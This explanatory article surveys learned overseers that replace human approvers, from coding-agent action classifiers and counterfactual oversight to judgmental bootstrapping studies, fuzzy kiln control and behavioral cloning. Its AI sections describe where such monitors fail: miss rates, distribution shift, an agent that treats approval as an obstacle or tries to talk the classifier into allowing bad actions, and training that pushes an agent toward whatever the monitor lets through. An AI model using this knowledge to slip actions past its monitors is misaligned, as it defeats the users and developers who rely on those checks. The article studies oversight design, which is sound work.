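# Replacing human overseers with learned models of their judgment

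## What is being replaced, and by what?

An overseer watches a system at work and can approve, block, correct or rate what it does. Overseers have traditionally been people, who are slow at this work, expensive and easily tired. Engineers have therefore recorded overseers' decisions, or written down the standards behind them, and built models, called learned overseers, that make the decisions instead. Learned overseers have replaced people in industrial control and chatbot training, and since 2026 they have also approved commands for coding agents, which are programs that write and run software with little supervision.

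Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's machine. Some commands can do damage, such as deleting a shared branch, so it used to wait for the user to click "approve". Users approved 97% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have skipped this step by default. Instead, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) checks the riskier actions and blocks those it rates as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

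OpenAI had added a similar option to its agent, Codex, in April. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, and needs permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 of which would once have interrupted the user. A separate agent reviewed those 720 and refused seven, and in three of the seven cases Codex stopped and asked a person. The sandbox and its limits stayed the same. The option changed "who reviews eligible escalation requests", according to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's manual page for the feature. Michael and Roesner, in a survey cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), compared five commercial agents and found that many forced users to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions by a language model.

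### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe.

Under that definition, no model can perform human oversight, however good it gets; it can only support the people who do. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires natural persons to oversee high-risk systems. But a model could well meet the definition's own measure of success, which explains a good part of the disagreement about learned overseers. Someone who counts harms prevented may see the replacement as an improvement, while someone who wants a person watching may find that there no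 longer is one.

It also matters when the overseer steps in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts human involvement by its causal role. A person whose approval the system needs before anything happens is a "gate". A person who watches a system that runs without approval, and can stop or redirect it, is a "switch". Others set limits in advance, or review a batch of decisions afterward and change how the system behaves from then on. Rating is closest to this later review, because a person who scores a chatbot's answers stops none of them, and the scores only affect later answers, through training.

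The Claude Code user used to approve or block the agent's actions. The classifier now does this, while the user writes settings beforehand and steps in when the agent gets stuck. Gaube and colleagues would describe this as a change in the real-time layer of oversight, which deals with single outputs. Above it are a systemic layer, where people look for patterns across many decisions and redesign the system, and a compliance layer, where they enforce laws and contracts. A company can automate the real-time layer and keep people in the other two.

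The person approving commands may not have been overseeing anything. Baum and Laux argue that someone who clicks "approve" every time without judging is not an overseer. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, adopt four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on a judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that these conditions were unmet, because most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. Whether a classifier improves oversight depends largely on what it replaces. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers recommend the classifier over having no checks at all, but concede that it is arguably a step backwards for somebody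 who reviews every action carefully.

### Three substitutes

Learned overseers differ in where the human judgment gets in. It can come in through recorded interventions, through comparisons, or through written instructions.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to replace a person who watched a game-playing agent and blocked its unacceptable actions. They recorded each situation and proposed action, and labelled it by whether the person had blocked the action. Once the classifier trained on these labels did well on held-out examples, it took over from the person. They called it a "Blocker", a term that can apply to any learned overseer that stops individual actions before they take effect. Nobody has to write a definition of catastrophe, because the classifier learns what to block from the labels.

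Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, applied the idea to privacy. They collected decisions from 205 people about which personal data an AI agent might share, and built a model to predict such decisions. Its predictions matched the users' decisions 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when its confidence was high. Without any record of a particular user's choices, accuracy was 66.9%, and a record of that user's answers to just one to four queries improved it by 10.8%.

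People's comparisons of an AI system's outputs can be used to train a reward model, which then scores the system's outputs during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a model to predict the answers, while the agent was trained to earn high scores from it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the model scored the rest. A reward model shapes what the system becomes but doesn't block any of its outputs. This role is awkward because the system is being trained to raise the scores used to judge it.

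A general AI model can be given the criteria as written instructions and apply them. The same approach can produce ratings for training (AI feedback) or block actions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this approach with older safety classifiers, which learn from thousands of labeled examples and have to infer the policy behind the labels. The newer model receives the policy along with each case, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

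An instructed overseer often has no training on the past decisions of the people it replaces. The Claude Code classifier, in the version that Anthropic described, was a general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt containing more than twenty rules about what to block. This may be an advantage, since a faithful copy of users who approve 97% of requests would approve nearly everything. But it means that the classifier applies the standards of whoever wrote the rules, as the model interprets them, rather than those of the programmer who used to approve or refuse each request. Anthropic used human decisions mainly to test the classifier, on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The line between instruction and imitation isn't always clear. OpenAI, for example, began its internal version by rewarding a model for matching the correct judgments of human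 experts.

All of these differ from a model trained on outcomes. For a pump in a chemical plant, a model trained on outcomes learns from past breakdowns to predict whether the pump will fail, while a model of the operator predicts whether the operator would have shut it down. The predictions differ when the operator is wrong about pumps, and then the outcome model is better. They also differ when the operator cares about something that the breakdown records leave out, such as a repair crew standing next to the pump. A model can learn from outcomes only after they have happened. Saunders and colleagues make this point about agents that learn purely by trial and error, which avoid a catastrophic action only after they have tried it or something like it.

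### The human in the counterfactual loop

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano, who led the work on comparisons, described a system that does what it predicts a human would have told it to do. The system consults an actual human with only a very small probability.

Each time the system needs feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads once in 100,000 flips. On heads, a human gets the relevant context and gives a judgment, possibly long after the decision. On tails, no human sees the case. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. So the human's judgment doesn't determine the system's action even when the coin comes up heads. It gives the predictor something definite to be right or wrong about, and this works only if the predictor can't foresee the flip.

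Christiano expected several advantages. One person could oversee many machines, and the machines could act in seconds on a judgment that would take the person hours. Because consultations are rare, the human can think longer about each one and make fewer mistakes. A whole group could fill the role, even a democracy. The arrangement would also account for objections that nobody had thought to write down. A rule such as "buy whatever will be worth more tomorrow" could lead to an illegal or unethical purchase, and a good predictor would anticipate the human's objection. To test whether the predictor is good enough, Christiano suggested recording the context of some decisions, letting people deliberate about them at length, and checking whether the AI or a human in the moment better predicts the result.

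There are two reasons not to let the probability of consulting a human fall to zero. The first is that people forget what they are supposed to do if they step in too rarely. Christiano thought this was a weak constraint, because one person overseeing thousands of machines would still review a few decisions every day. The second is that the predictor needs training data. A weak predictor may have to consult its overseer regularly, though a sophisticated one might need few direct observations because it can infer a lot from other things people say and do.

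Christiano claimed that with a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that would also have occurred with human oversight. This is close to true by definition and helps in finding out what went wrong, but it sets no limit on how many prediction errors there are or how bad they get. Christiano saw this too, and the project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) treats harm from wrongly predicting the operator as the problem to solve for safety. Someone replying on Arbital argued for keeping real humans in the loop because, in some critical new case, an action might be obviously objectionable to a human but not to a model that knows only the human's earlier objections.

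The coin also has the advantage of picking cases regardless of how safe they look to the model. Claude Code instead brings the user back after its classifier blocks commands, so it asks no one about a dangerous command that the classifier allows.

### Misses, false alarms and shifting cases

When dangerous commands are rare, accuracy alone is a poor measure of an overseer. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. One overseer approves 2 of the 10 dangerous commands and blocks 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. A second overseer approves everything. It is 99% accurate because it is right about the 990 harmless commands, but its miss rate is 100%.

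The false alarm rate and the miss rate usually trade off, because a more suspicious overseer catches more of the bad cases but also flags more of the good ones. Anthropic measured this on its own two-stage classifier. The first stage, a fast filter tuned to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and cut false alarms to 0.4%, or from about 850 actions to about 40. But on 52 real dangerous actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine missed actions.

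The same two-stage classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Both numbers are specific to the cases tested, because a miss rate depends on the cases as well as the overseer. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later used on, can therefore make oversight worse even if the model stays the same. Suppose a blocker misses 5% of dangerous file deletions and 50% of dangerous database commands. If nine in ten dangerous commands are file deletions and the rest are database commands, its overall miss rate is 9.5%. If the mix changes to half and half, the rate rises to 27.5%.

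The overseen system can cause such a shift itself. Saunders and colleagues note that while an agent is still learning, its behavior keeps changing, so the blocker gradually faces situations unlike those in its training data. They suggested bringing the human back for further rounds of labeling.

### What could get lost

A substitute can be better than human oversight in one respect and worse in another, and error rates capture only some of these differences. Models have the most obvious advantage in coverage, the share of a system's actions that are checked, because each model review costs little. Even so, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in the Codex snapshot stayed inside the sandbox and got no review. Consistency means treating similar cases the same way, whatever the time of day. In Anthropic's tests, people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while the classifier's catch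 rate held steady.

Tests are best at measuring whether an overseer detects known dangers, because someone has to know about a danger to put it in a test. For the same reason, judgment in new situations, where the overseer has no rule or precedent, is much harder to measure. A related property is the ability to change standards. A person can adopt a new standard overnight, while an instructed model changes when someone edits its instructions, and a model fitted to old labels needs new ones.

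Developers have to design the overseer to be independent of the system it oversees. Trębacz and colleagues gave approval to a separate agent because the one doing the task is under pressure to treat an approval request as one more obstacle. Anthropic removes the coding agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The reviewer in Codex, however, is another Codex agent, so it may have the same blind spots as the agent it reviews, despite its separate role.

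Decisions also require answerability, meaning that someone must be able to explain them and bear the consequences. Error rates don't measure this, and having a human nearby doesn't guarantee it. Chiodo and colleagues warn that the human can become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a faulty system that stays in use.

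## When does a model of a judge do better than the judge?

A model fitted to a person's decisions can be more accurate than the person. Psychologists showed this in the 1960s and 1970s with very simple models, and the method became known as judgmental bootstrapping. They were predicting things like diagnoses and grades, and they knew the right answers, so they could score the person and the model on the same cases, which is hard to do with most overseers.

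### Turning judgments into an equation

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who estimates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. To bootstrap the psychologist, someone first codes the cues, recording as numbers the facts the psychologist uses, such as the number of past attempts and whether the caller has a weapon. The psychologist then rates a set of callers, and a linear regression finds the weight for each cue that makes the weighted sum as close as possible to those ratings. The equation then rates new callers, freeing the psychologist for other work. Bowman proposed something similar for managers in 1963.

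Bootstrapping fits an equation to the judge's ratings, so it doesn't require knowing which callers went on to attempt suicide. Fitting the equation directly to outcomes would be better if there were enough reliable ones, and Goldberg proposed bootstrapping only for jobs where outcomes are missing or patchy.

Goldberg argued that a model can be more accurate than the judge it copies because people are inconsistent. A clinician who is bored, ill or distracted may rate the same caller differently on Tuesday than on Monday, and these random swings make the ratings less accurate. The equation avoids them because it always gives the same rating to the same cues.

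Goldberg tested this on ratings that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each of them looked at the results of 861 psychiatric patients on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that gives 11 scores, and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and 47% had a diagnosis of psychosis. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed it depended on the pattern across the scores, so adding the scores up should have worked badly.

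The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical model's correlation was 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the clinician they were based on. To check that the models weren't just benefiting from being tested on the patients they had learned from, Goldberg also built each model from only a tenth of the patients, about 86, and compared it with its clinician on the other 775. The model still did better in 72% of comparisons.

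Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than modeling a typical clinician. The pooled ratings reached 0.35, and a model of the pooled ratings reached 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the inconsistency, so the model had little left to remove. But averaging requires all 29 clinicians to judge every case, while the model can be built from one set of their ratings.

### The lens model equation

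Goldberg could also work out when the model should win. The tool for this came from research on Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which a person judges something they can't observe directly by looking at a set of imperfect cues. The lens model equation splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
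- Re is how predictable the truth is from the cues. It is the correlation between the truth and the best possible weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs is how predictable the judge is from the cues. It is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that fits them best, and researchers usually call it consistency.
- G is how well the judge's use of the cues matches the right one. It is the correlation between those two weighted sums.
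- C is the judge's valid knowledge that the weighted sum misses. Subtract each weighted sum from the thing it predicts, and C is the correlation between what is left of the truth and what is left of the judgments.

The model of the judge is the judge's weighted sum, so a weighted sum predicts it perfectly and its Rs is 1. That makes √(1−Rs²) zero, so the second half of the equation is zero and the model's accuracy is G·Re.

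Suppose that G is 0.8, Re is 0.7 and Rs is 0.8. If C is zero, the judge scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.45, and the model scores 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If the judge also picks up on something that the weighted sum misses, so that C is 0.3, this adds 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.13. The judge then scores 0.58, slightly better than the model, which stays at 0.56. With these values of G, Re and Rs, the two are level when C is about 0.26.

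The model removes the judge's inconsistency, along with any valid knowledge it doesn't capture. "Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for Rs, because a judge who follows a complicated rule perfectly can have a low Rs. Someone who objects to deleting files only when the folder is shared and has no backup always judges the same case the same way, but a weighted sum can't fully reproduce that rule, and the regression treats the rest of it as noise.

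In Goldberg's data, the typical clinician had a G of 0.68, an Re of 0.46, an Rs of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. The clinicians knew something that the models missed, but this raised their accuracy by only about 0.05, while inconsistency lowered it by about 0.07. In one of the seven groups of patients, where C averaged 0.19, the typical clinician was more accurate than the typical model (0.20 versus 0.13).

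### Random weights

*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) withdraws the obvious explanation for Goldberg's result, which is that the model keeps the judge's expertise and drops the noise. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, wrote "I was wrong" about this explanation, which he had argued for in 1971.

Dawes had tried throwing the experts' weights away. For each prediction task, a research assistant built 10,000 linear models with random weights and kept only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favor. If the judges' skill was in the weights, these models should have done much worse than the models of the judges. On average they did about as well or better. In 1979 Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gave these correlations for five tasks:

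| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on real outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from test scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
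| Faculty ratings of graduate students, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges on every task, and better than the models of the judges on three. Equal weights did better still, and beat regression on the real outcomes in three of the four tasks that allow the comparison. Dawes explained that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights are more useful than equal ones.

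The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues usually give similar results. If one sum counts the first of two unrelated cues double and another counts the second double, the two sums still have a correlation of 0.80. The tasks also had cues whose effects kept the same direction whatever the other cues showed. The value of an ellipse, for example, was calculated by multiplying its size, eccentricity and grayness in pairs and adding the results. That isn't a weighted sum, but increasing any of the three always raised the value, so a plain sum came very close.

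Dawes still saw a role for experts, because somebody has to know which cues to look at and which way each one points. He thought people are good at this but bad at adding the cues up. In a study by Einhorn, doctors coded what they saw in biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

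If most of an overseer's value lies in knowing what to look for, people may be able to write that down, and a model trained on thousands of their decisions may add little to a good checklist. This is some support for overseers that work from written instructions, but it is limited because all five tasks came with a short list of good cues that somebody had already chosen.

### How large is the gain?

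*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) later pooled such studies from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks or experimental settings (249 in the 2008 journal version). The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and their models' averaged 0.64. The models' figure is a bit too high because it is G·Re calculated on the same cases the models were fitted to, and Karelaia and Hogarth say that only new cases can really test a model.

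The models' gain over the judges shrank with expertise, from 0.11 for novices to 0.05 for people with some training and only 0.01 for experts. The experts weren't more accurate overall, but more of their accuracy came from knowledge that a weighted sum can't capture (their C averaged 0.17, against 0.03 for novices). The gain was also larger in laboratories (0.10) than in field studies (0.06). Karelaia and Hogarth think this is probably because many experiments held C at zero, which left the judges nothing useful to know beyond the weighted sum.

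Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave the judges feedback during the task, because people in real jobs rarely get any. Across the remaining 35 studies, which covered 52 tasks, the average gain was 0.07. They count 42 of the tasks as wins for the model, although six of the gains they list are 0.00. Again the models helped novices (0.12) more than experts (0.03).

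The average gain from replacing judges with their models was 0.00 in medicine, 0.02 in business, 0.11 in education and 0.14 in psychology, but the margin of error for each includes zero. The psychology figure depends heavily on one experiment in which eight students guessed other people's scores on an attitude scale. Their models did better than they did by 0.73 and 0.67 on two tasks, and without those tasks the psychology average would be about 0.04. Judges did better than their models in some tasks, such as estimating IQ from inkblot tests, and weather forecasters and their models did equally well at predicting temperature and rain.

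Kaufmann and Wittmann prefer a much higher estimate, 0.23, which corrects for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. The correction comes from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann. After the correction, the models help experts slightly more than novices, so the pattern for expertise isn't settled. But the corrected figure applies to judgments and outcomes measured without error, which nobody has in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues also left out C, the one term that favors the judge, because it is usually small. The uncorrected 0.07 is probably closer to what someone using a model would see.

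In nearly all of this research, the model handled the same kind of case that the judge had learned on. *Improving out-of-population prediction* (Hardy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined other kinds of cases. In the study, 1,440 people in the United States guessed each month's average high temperature in three cities: one in the US, one abroad in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. None of the participants got feedback, but half could look at a model's temperatures for an American city of their choice.

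The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 guesses for a city and used the curve in place of the guesses. People working alone were off by 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit on average, and the curve cut that error by 0.75 degrees. For those with help, it cut the average error by 0.63 degrees. The curve helped most in the southern hemisphere and made no clear difference for US cities. Averaging the guesses for the months before and after worked about as well.

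So bootstrapping can still help when people know little about the subject, perhaps because their guesses are most erratic then. But each curve came from a person's own guesses about the city it was used for, so Hardy and colleagues didn't test whether a model of someone's judgments about familiar cases works on unfamiliar ones. The curve also can't supply missing knowledge. If a participant thought that July is hot in Sydney, smoothing their guesses would preserve that mistake. Seeing real temperatures from an American city cut the average error by 3.4 degrees, several times as much as the smoothing did.

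### What carries over to overseeing machines

Human overseers are also inconsistent, for example when their attention slips late in a long session. Bootstrapping removes this kind of error. But the psychologists worked under much easier conditions.

In these studies, someone had already coded each case as a short row of numbers, and the judge and the model got the same row. Dawes noted in 1972 that a clinician who meets a patient may also use things that nobody codes, such as whether they like the patient, and that the studies leave these out. Similarly, a programmer asked to approve a command may know that a colleague is halfway through work on that branch, which may not appear in the text that a classifier receives. Karelaia and Hogarth have some evidence on this from 40 of their settings, in which the judges had to work out the values of the cues themselves and often had to find the cues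 as well. The model's advantage in those settings was 0.05 and C was 0.13, compared with 0.10 and 0.03 where the experimenters supplied the values.

Even when the cues are supplied, how they are coded can decide whether the model does better than the judge. In 1979 Dawes knew of only one published case where bootstrapping had failed. In that study, Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time, against 72% for their models. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had extreme values, and 72% of the models did better than their loan officers. An overseer's cues can be harder to put on any scale, because the same cue can be good or bad depending on the session. Deleting files is a bad sign in most sessions, but it is the right thing to do when the user has asked for a cleanup.

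A large neural network can learn exceptions like this and read raw text without anyone coding the cues, so it should lose less of the judge's knowledge than a weighted sum does. But some of the old gain came from the model being so simple, because an equation with 11 weights can't reproduce the errors a clinician makes on a bad day. A network with billions of weights may learn some of those mistakes along with the rules. A language model also doesn't automatically have an Rs of 1, since its answer can change when the same case is worded differently.

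Dangerous cases were also common in these studies. A tenth of Goldberg's patients would include about 40 with psychosis, which is enough to learn from. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a sample of the same size (86 commands) will probably include one dangerous command or none.

Most of these studies compare correlations, and Karelaia and Hogarth point out that this amounts to treating errors in both directions as equally bad. Remus and Jenicke made the same objection in 1978, arguing that wrongly labelling a patient psychotic is surely not as harmful as wrongly labelling one neurotic, or is more so. Dawes replied that most such decisions are about picking the best candidates from a group, and that correlation is a good measure of how well a method ranks them. That works for graduate admissions, and it would work for choosing which hundred of an agent's actions a person should audit.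 But a blocker doesn't select a fixed number of actions, and letting through one database deletion can do far more harm than many needless interruptions.

The researchers could tell that the models were better because they knew the outcomes. Goldberg thought it reasonable to assume that models would also be better where nobody knows the outcomes. Overseers often don't learn the outcomes, because nobody sees what a blocked command would have done. Without outcomes, it is also hard to tell which judges to copy. In Goldberg's data, the clinicians whose judgments a weighted sum predicted best were no more accurate than the rest, and agreement with the group didn't reliably identify the best clinician either. If all the judges share a mistaken belief about a cue, the model will repeat the mistake every time.

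Finally, Goldberg's patients had no reason to care about the equation, which came later and had no effect on them. Training, by contrast, can push an AI agent toward whatever its overseer lets through. Perfect consistency then becomes a drawback, because a fixed equation that misses something once will miss it every time, while a tired human may catch on the third attempt what they missed on the first two.

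## What happened when models copied industrial operators?

In a factory, each decision affects the next one, whereas a clinician's rating doesn't change the next patient. A manager who orders too much production this month starts the next month with excess stock, and an operator who cuts a kiln's fuel soon has to manage a cooler kiln. Researchers have built models of people in these jobs since the 1960s, and some of the models have run real plants.

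### Rules from managers' past decisions

In *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, Bowman (1963) studied managers who regularly decide how much to produce and how many people to employ. The usual mathematical approach was to list the costs and calculate the cheapest plan. Bowman instead fitted an equation to the managers' past decisions and proposed using it to make future ones.

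Bowman thought that experienced managers get these decisions about right on average, and lose money mainly by being erratic. Remus (1974), in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, works out when that is true. If costs rise with the square of the distance from the cheapest decision, then

expected extra cost = c(d² + s²)

where c is how steeply costs rise, d is the distance between the manager's average decision and the cheapest one, and s is the standard deviation of the decisions around their average. Suppose that the cheapest output is 100 units, and that a manager who faces the same situation many times orders 103 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The extra cost is then c × (9 + 64), or 73c. A rule that always orders 103 keeps the manager's bias and costs only 9c. Erratic decisions cost more than biased ones whenever s is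 larger than d.

Bowman tested rules modeled on managers' decisions at companies that made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. Armstrong (2001) reports in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* that the rules would have improved on the managers' actual decisions in three of the four. Kunreuther later built a rule with just two variables for an electronics firm, partly by asking the managers how they decided. Kunreuther estimated that it would have let the firm hold 25% less inventory while giving better service. In 1974, Moskowitz gave 86 managers a simulated production problem, and none did better than the model of their own decisions.

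The results at the electronics firm also showed where such a rule fails. Kunreuther (1969) reports in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* that the rule did considerably better than the managers' first production plans, which they made when they knew little about future sales. When they revised the plans, they had reliable information about how particular items would sell, and their decisions were clearly better than the rule's, which in lens model terms means that their C was high.

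Later experiments supported the method better than they supported Bowman's explanation for it. *Information and Decision Systems for Production Planning* describes an experiment that varied how far ahead people's forecasts reached and how wrong they were, and its results agreed with Bowman. But Remus had students run competing companies in a business game for eight rounds, and found that the lower-ranked teams were more erratic and more biased. The game had no known best decision, so Remus measured bias as the distance from rules fitted to the players' own behavior. A rule fitted to biased decisions keeps the bias. Diehl and Sterman, for example, found that people managing a simulated inventory ignored important information about supplies on the way, and a rule that copied them would ignore it too.

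The savings in real companies were also hypothetical. Bowman and Kunreuther compared plans on paper, so neither result shows what happens when a factory follows a rule and has to deal with the consequences of the rule's earlier decisions.

### The cement kiln

Cement kilns were a more practical test. A kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns once or twice a minute while limestone, clay and sand move through it toward a flame. After three or four hours, the material comes out as clinker, which is later ground into cement. Conditions near the flame are hard to measure directly, and operators can see a mistake in the quality of the clinker only after a long delay.

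From the mid-1960s, engineers tried to automate kilns using mathematical models of the process, but the results were disappointing. Human operators controlled kilns without such a model, so Holmblad and Østergaard, at the Danish company F. L. Smidth, turned the operators' methods into rules for a computer. *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* dates the first experiments of this kind at a cement plant to 1978.

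Much of the knowledge used in the controller was already in print. Jantzen (1998), in *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*, traces the rules to a textbook for kiln operators by Peray and Waddell, which lists what to do under each combination of conditions. For example, if the burning zone is fine but oxygen is low and the back end of the kiln is too hot, the operator should reduce the fuel and slow the fan. The controller was therefore closer to today's overseers with written instructions than to a model fitted to recorded decisions.

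The remaining problem was that words like "low" and "slightly" have no sharp boundaries. Holmblad and Østergaard used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to a degree between 0 and 1. *Kiln Control* (1980), a seminar paper by an F. L. Smidth engineer, gives a simplified example with two measurements. One is free lime, the lime that hasn't combined with the other ingredients. Too much of it means the clinker is underburnt. The other is the torque on the motor that turns the kiln, which tends to fall when the burning zone cools. Each measurement has three possible descriptions, which makes nine combinations, each with its own change in fuel.

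In the example, free lime is 1.1% and the torque is falling slowly. The computer rates "high free lime" as 0.85 true and "constant torque" as 0.75 true. It takes the lower number, 0.75, as the match for that combination, and applies 75% of the fuel change that goes with it. Four of the nine situations match to some degree:

| Free lime | Torque | Match | Full fuel change (liters per hour) | Contribution |
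|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Constant | 0.75 | +150 | +113 |
| High | Dropping | 0.08 | +300 | +24 |
| OK | Constant | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| OK | Dropping | 0.07 | +150 | +11 |

The computer adds these up and increases the fuel by 148 liters per hour. This lets it respond gradually without anyone having to write an equation for the kiln.

*Kiln Control* reports that the computer was "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator, but could take over much of the dull routine. At Oregon Portland Cement, whose kiln made 1,500 tons a day, Skjøth (1984) reported smaller fluctuations and more consistent decisions, which depended less on each operator's personal philosophy. These reports come from the company that sold the controller and a company that used it, but they agree with the research on judges. The gain came from more consistent use of what good operators already knew.

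Operators kept the difficult parts of the job. *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* (Ostergaard and Gadeberg, 1990), a patent for F. L. Smidth, says that the controllers could usually be in charge 85–90% of the time. But operators still started the kiln by hand, which takes a lot of attention and carries a considerable risk of damaging it. They usually switched the controller on only once production had reached 70–100% of normal. The patent describes extra rules that let the controller take over at 30–35%. These were tested on one kiln, where they made the program about 50% longer. Even then, an operator had to preheat the kiln first, which could take up to 30 hours after a long repair. People also usually measured the quality of the clinker, one of the controller's most important inputs.

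The operator could also switch the controller off. Jantzen writes that it was up to the operator to judge whether manual or automatic control would work better, and that this could create conflicts. According to the textbook, the operator should do nothing when everything is normal, but should not get overconfident and should keep all conditions "under close observation". A controller can easily do nothing, but somebody still had to watch for trouble that didn't show up in its measurements.

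### Cloning pilots and crane operators

Kiln operators could explain much of what they did, but people often can't explain skills that depend on quick reactions. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes a study in which Urbančič and Bratko asked people operating simulated cranes for instructions that a beginner or a programmer could follow. Nobody managed to turn the instructions into a working controller, because the operators didn't know exactly how they controlled the cranes. One advised changing the force "a little before the next minimum" of a swing, which is hard to program without knowing when the minimum will come.

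Two students who had learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart had the same trouble. They spent about a week trying to write their method as a program, but no version completed the task. One of them later gave recordings of himself balancing the pole to a machine learning program, which produced several controllers that worked. Learning to act from recordings of what a person did in each situation is called behavioral cloning.

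The best-known early clones flew a simulated airplane. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe how Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie built them in 1992. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, taking off, making two turns and landing. The simulator recorded each control action with the plane's speed, height, angle and position from shortly before it, to allow for human reaction time. This gave about 90,000 records.

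The researchers split the route into seven stages. For each pilot and stage, they trained four decision trees, one for the elevator, one for the rollers, one for the thrust and one for the flaps. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to choose an action. One tree for take-off, for example, pulled the nose up if the plane was moving and its nose was still low, and otherwise left the elevator level. Hand-written code determined when each stage ended, so the program didn't learn the route itself.

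The clones flew very smoothly, sometimes better than the people they had learned from. Bain and Sammut call this the "clean-up effect". Pilots make slips and then correct them, and these actions produce branches of the decision tree that rest on only a few examples. The researchers pruned such branches until the tree could no longer fly the plane, and kept the smallest tree that could. Pruning removes inconsistency much as a regression does. But some of the smoothness came from the autopilot averaging each control's recent settings before applying them, which would have smoothed a human pilot's flying too.

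According to Bratko, clones occasionally did better than the people they copied in every area researchers had tried, including cranes, but their control wasn't always smoother. One successful pole-balancing clone changed the direction of its push about five times as often as the person it had copied. A clone can do the job without working the way the person does, so its success doesn't show that it has captured their skill.

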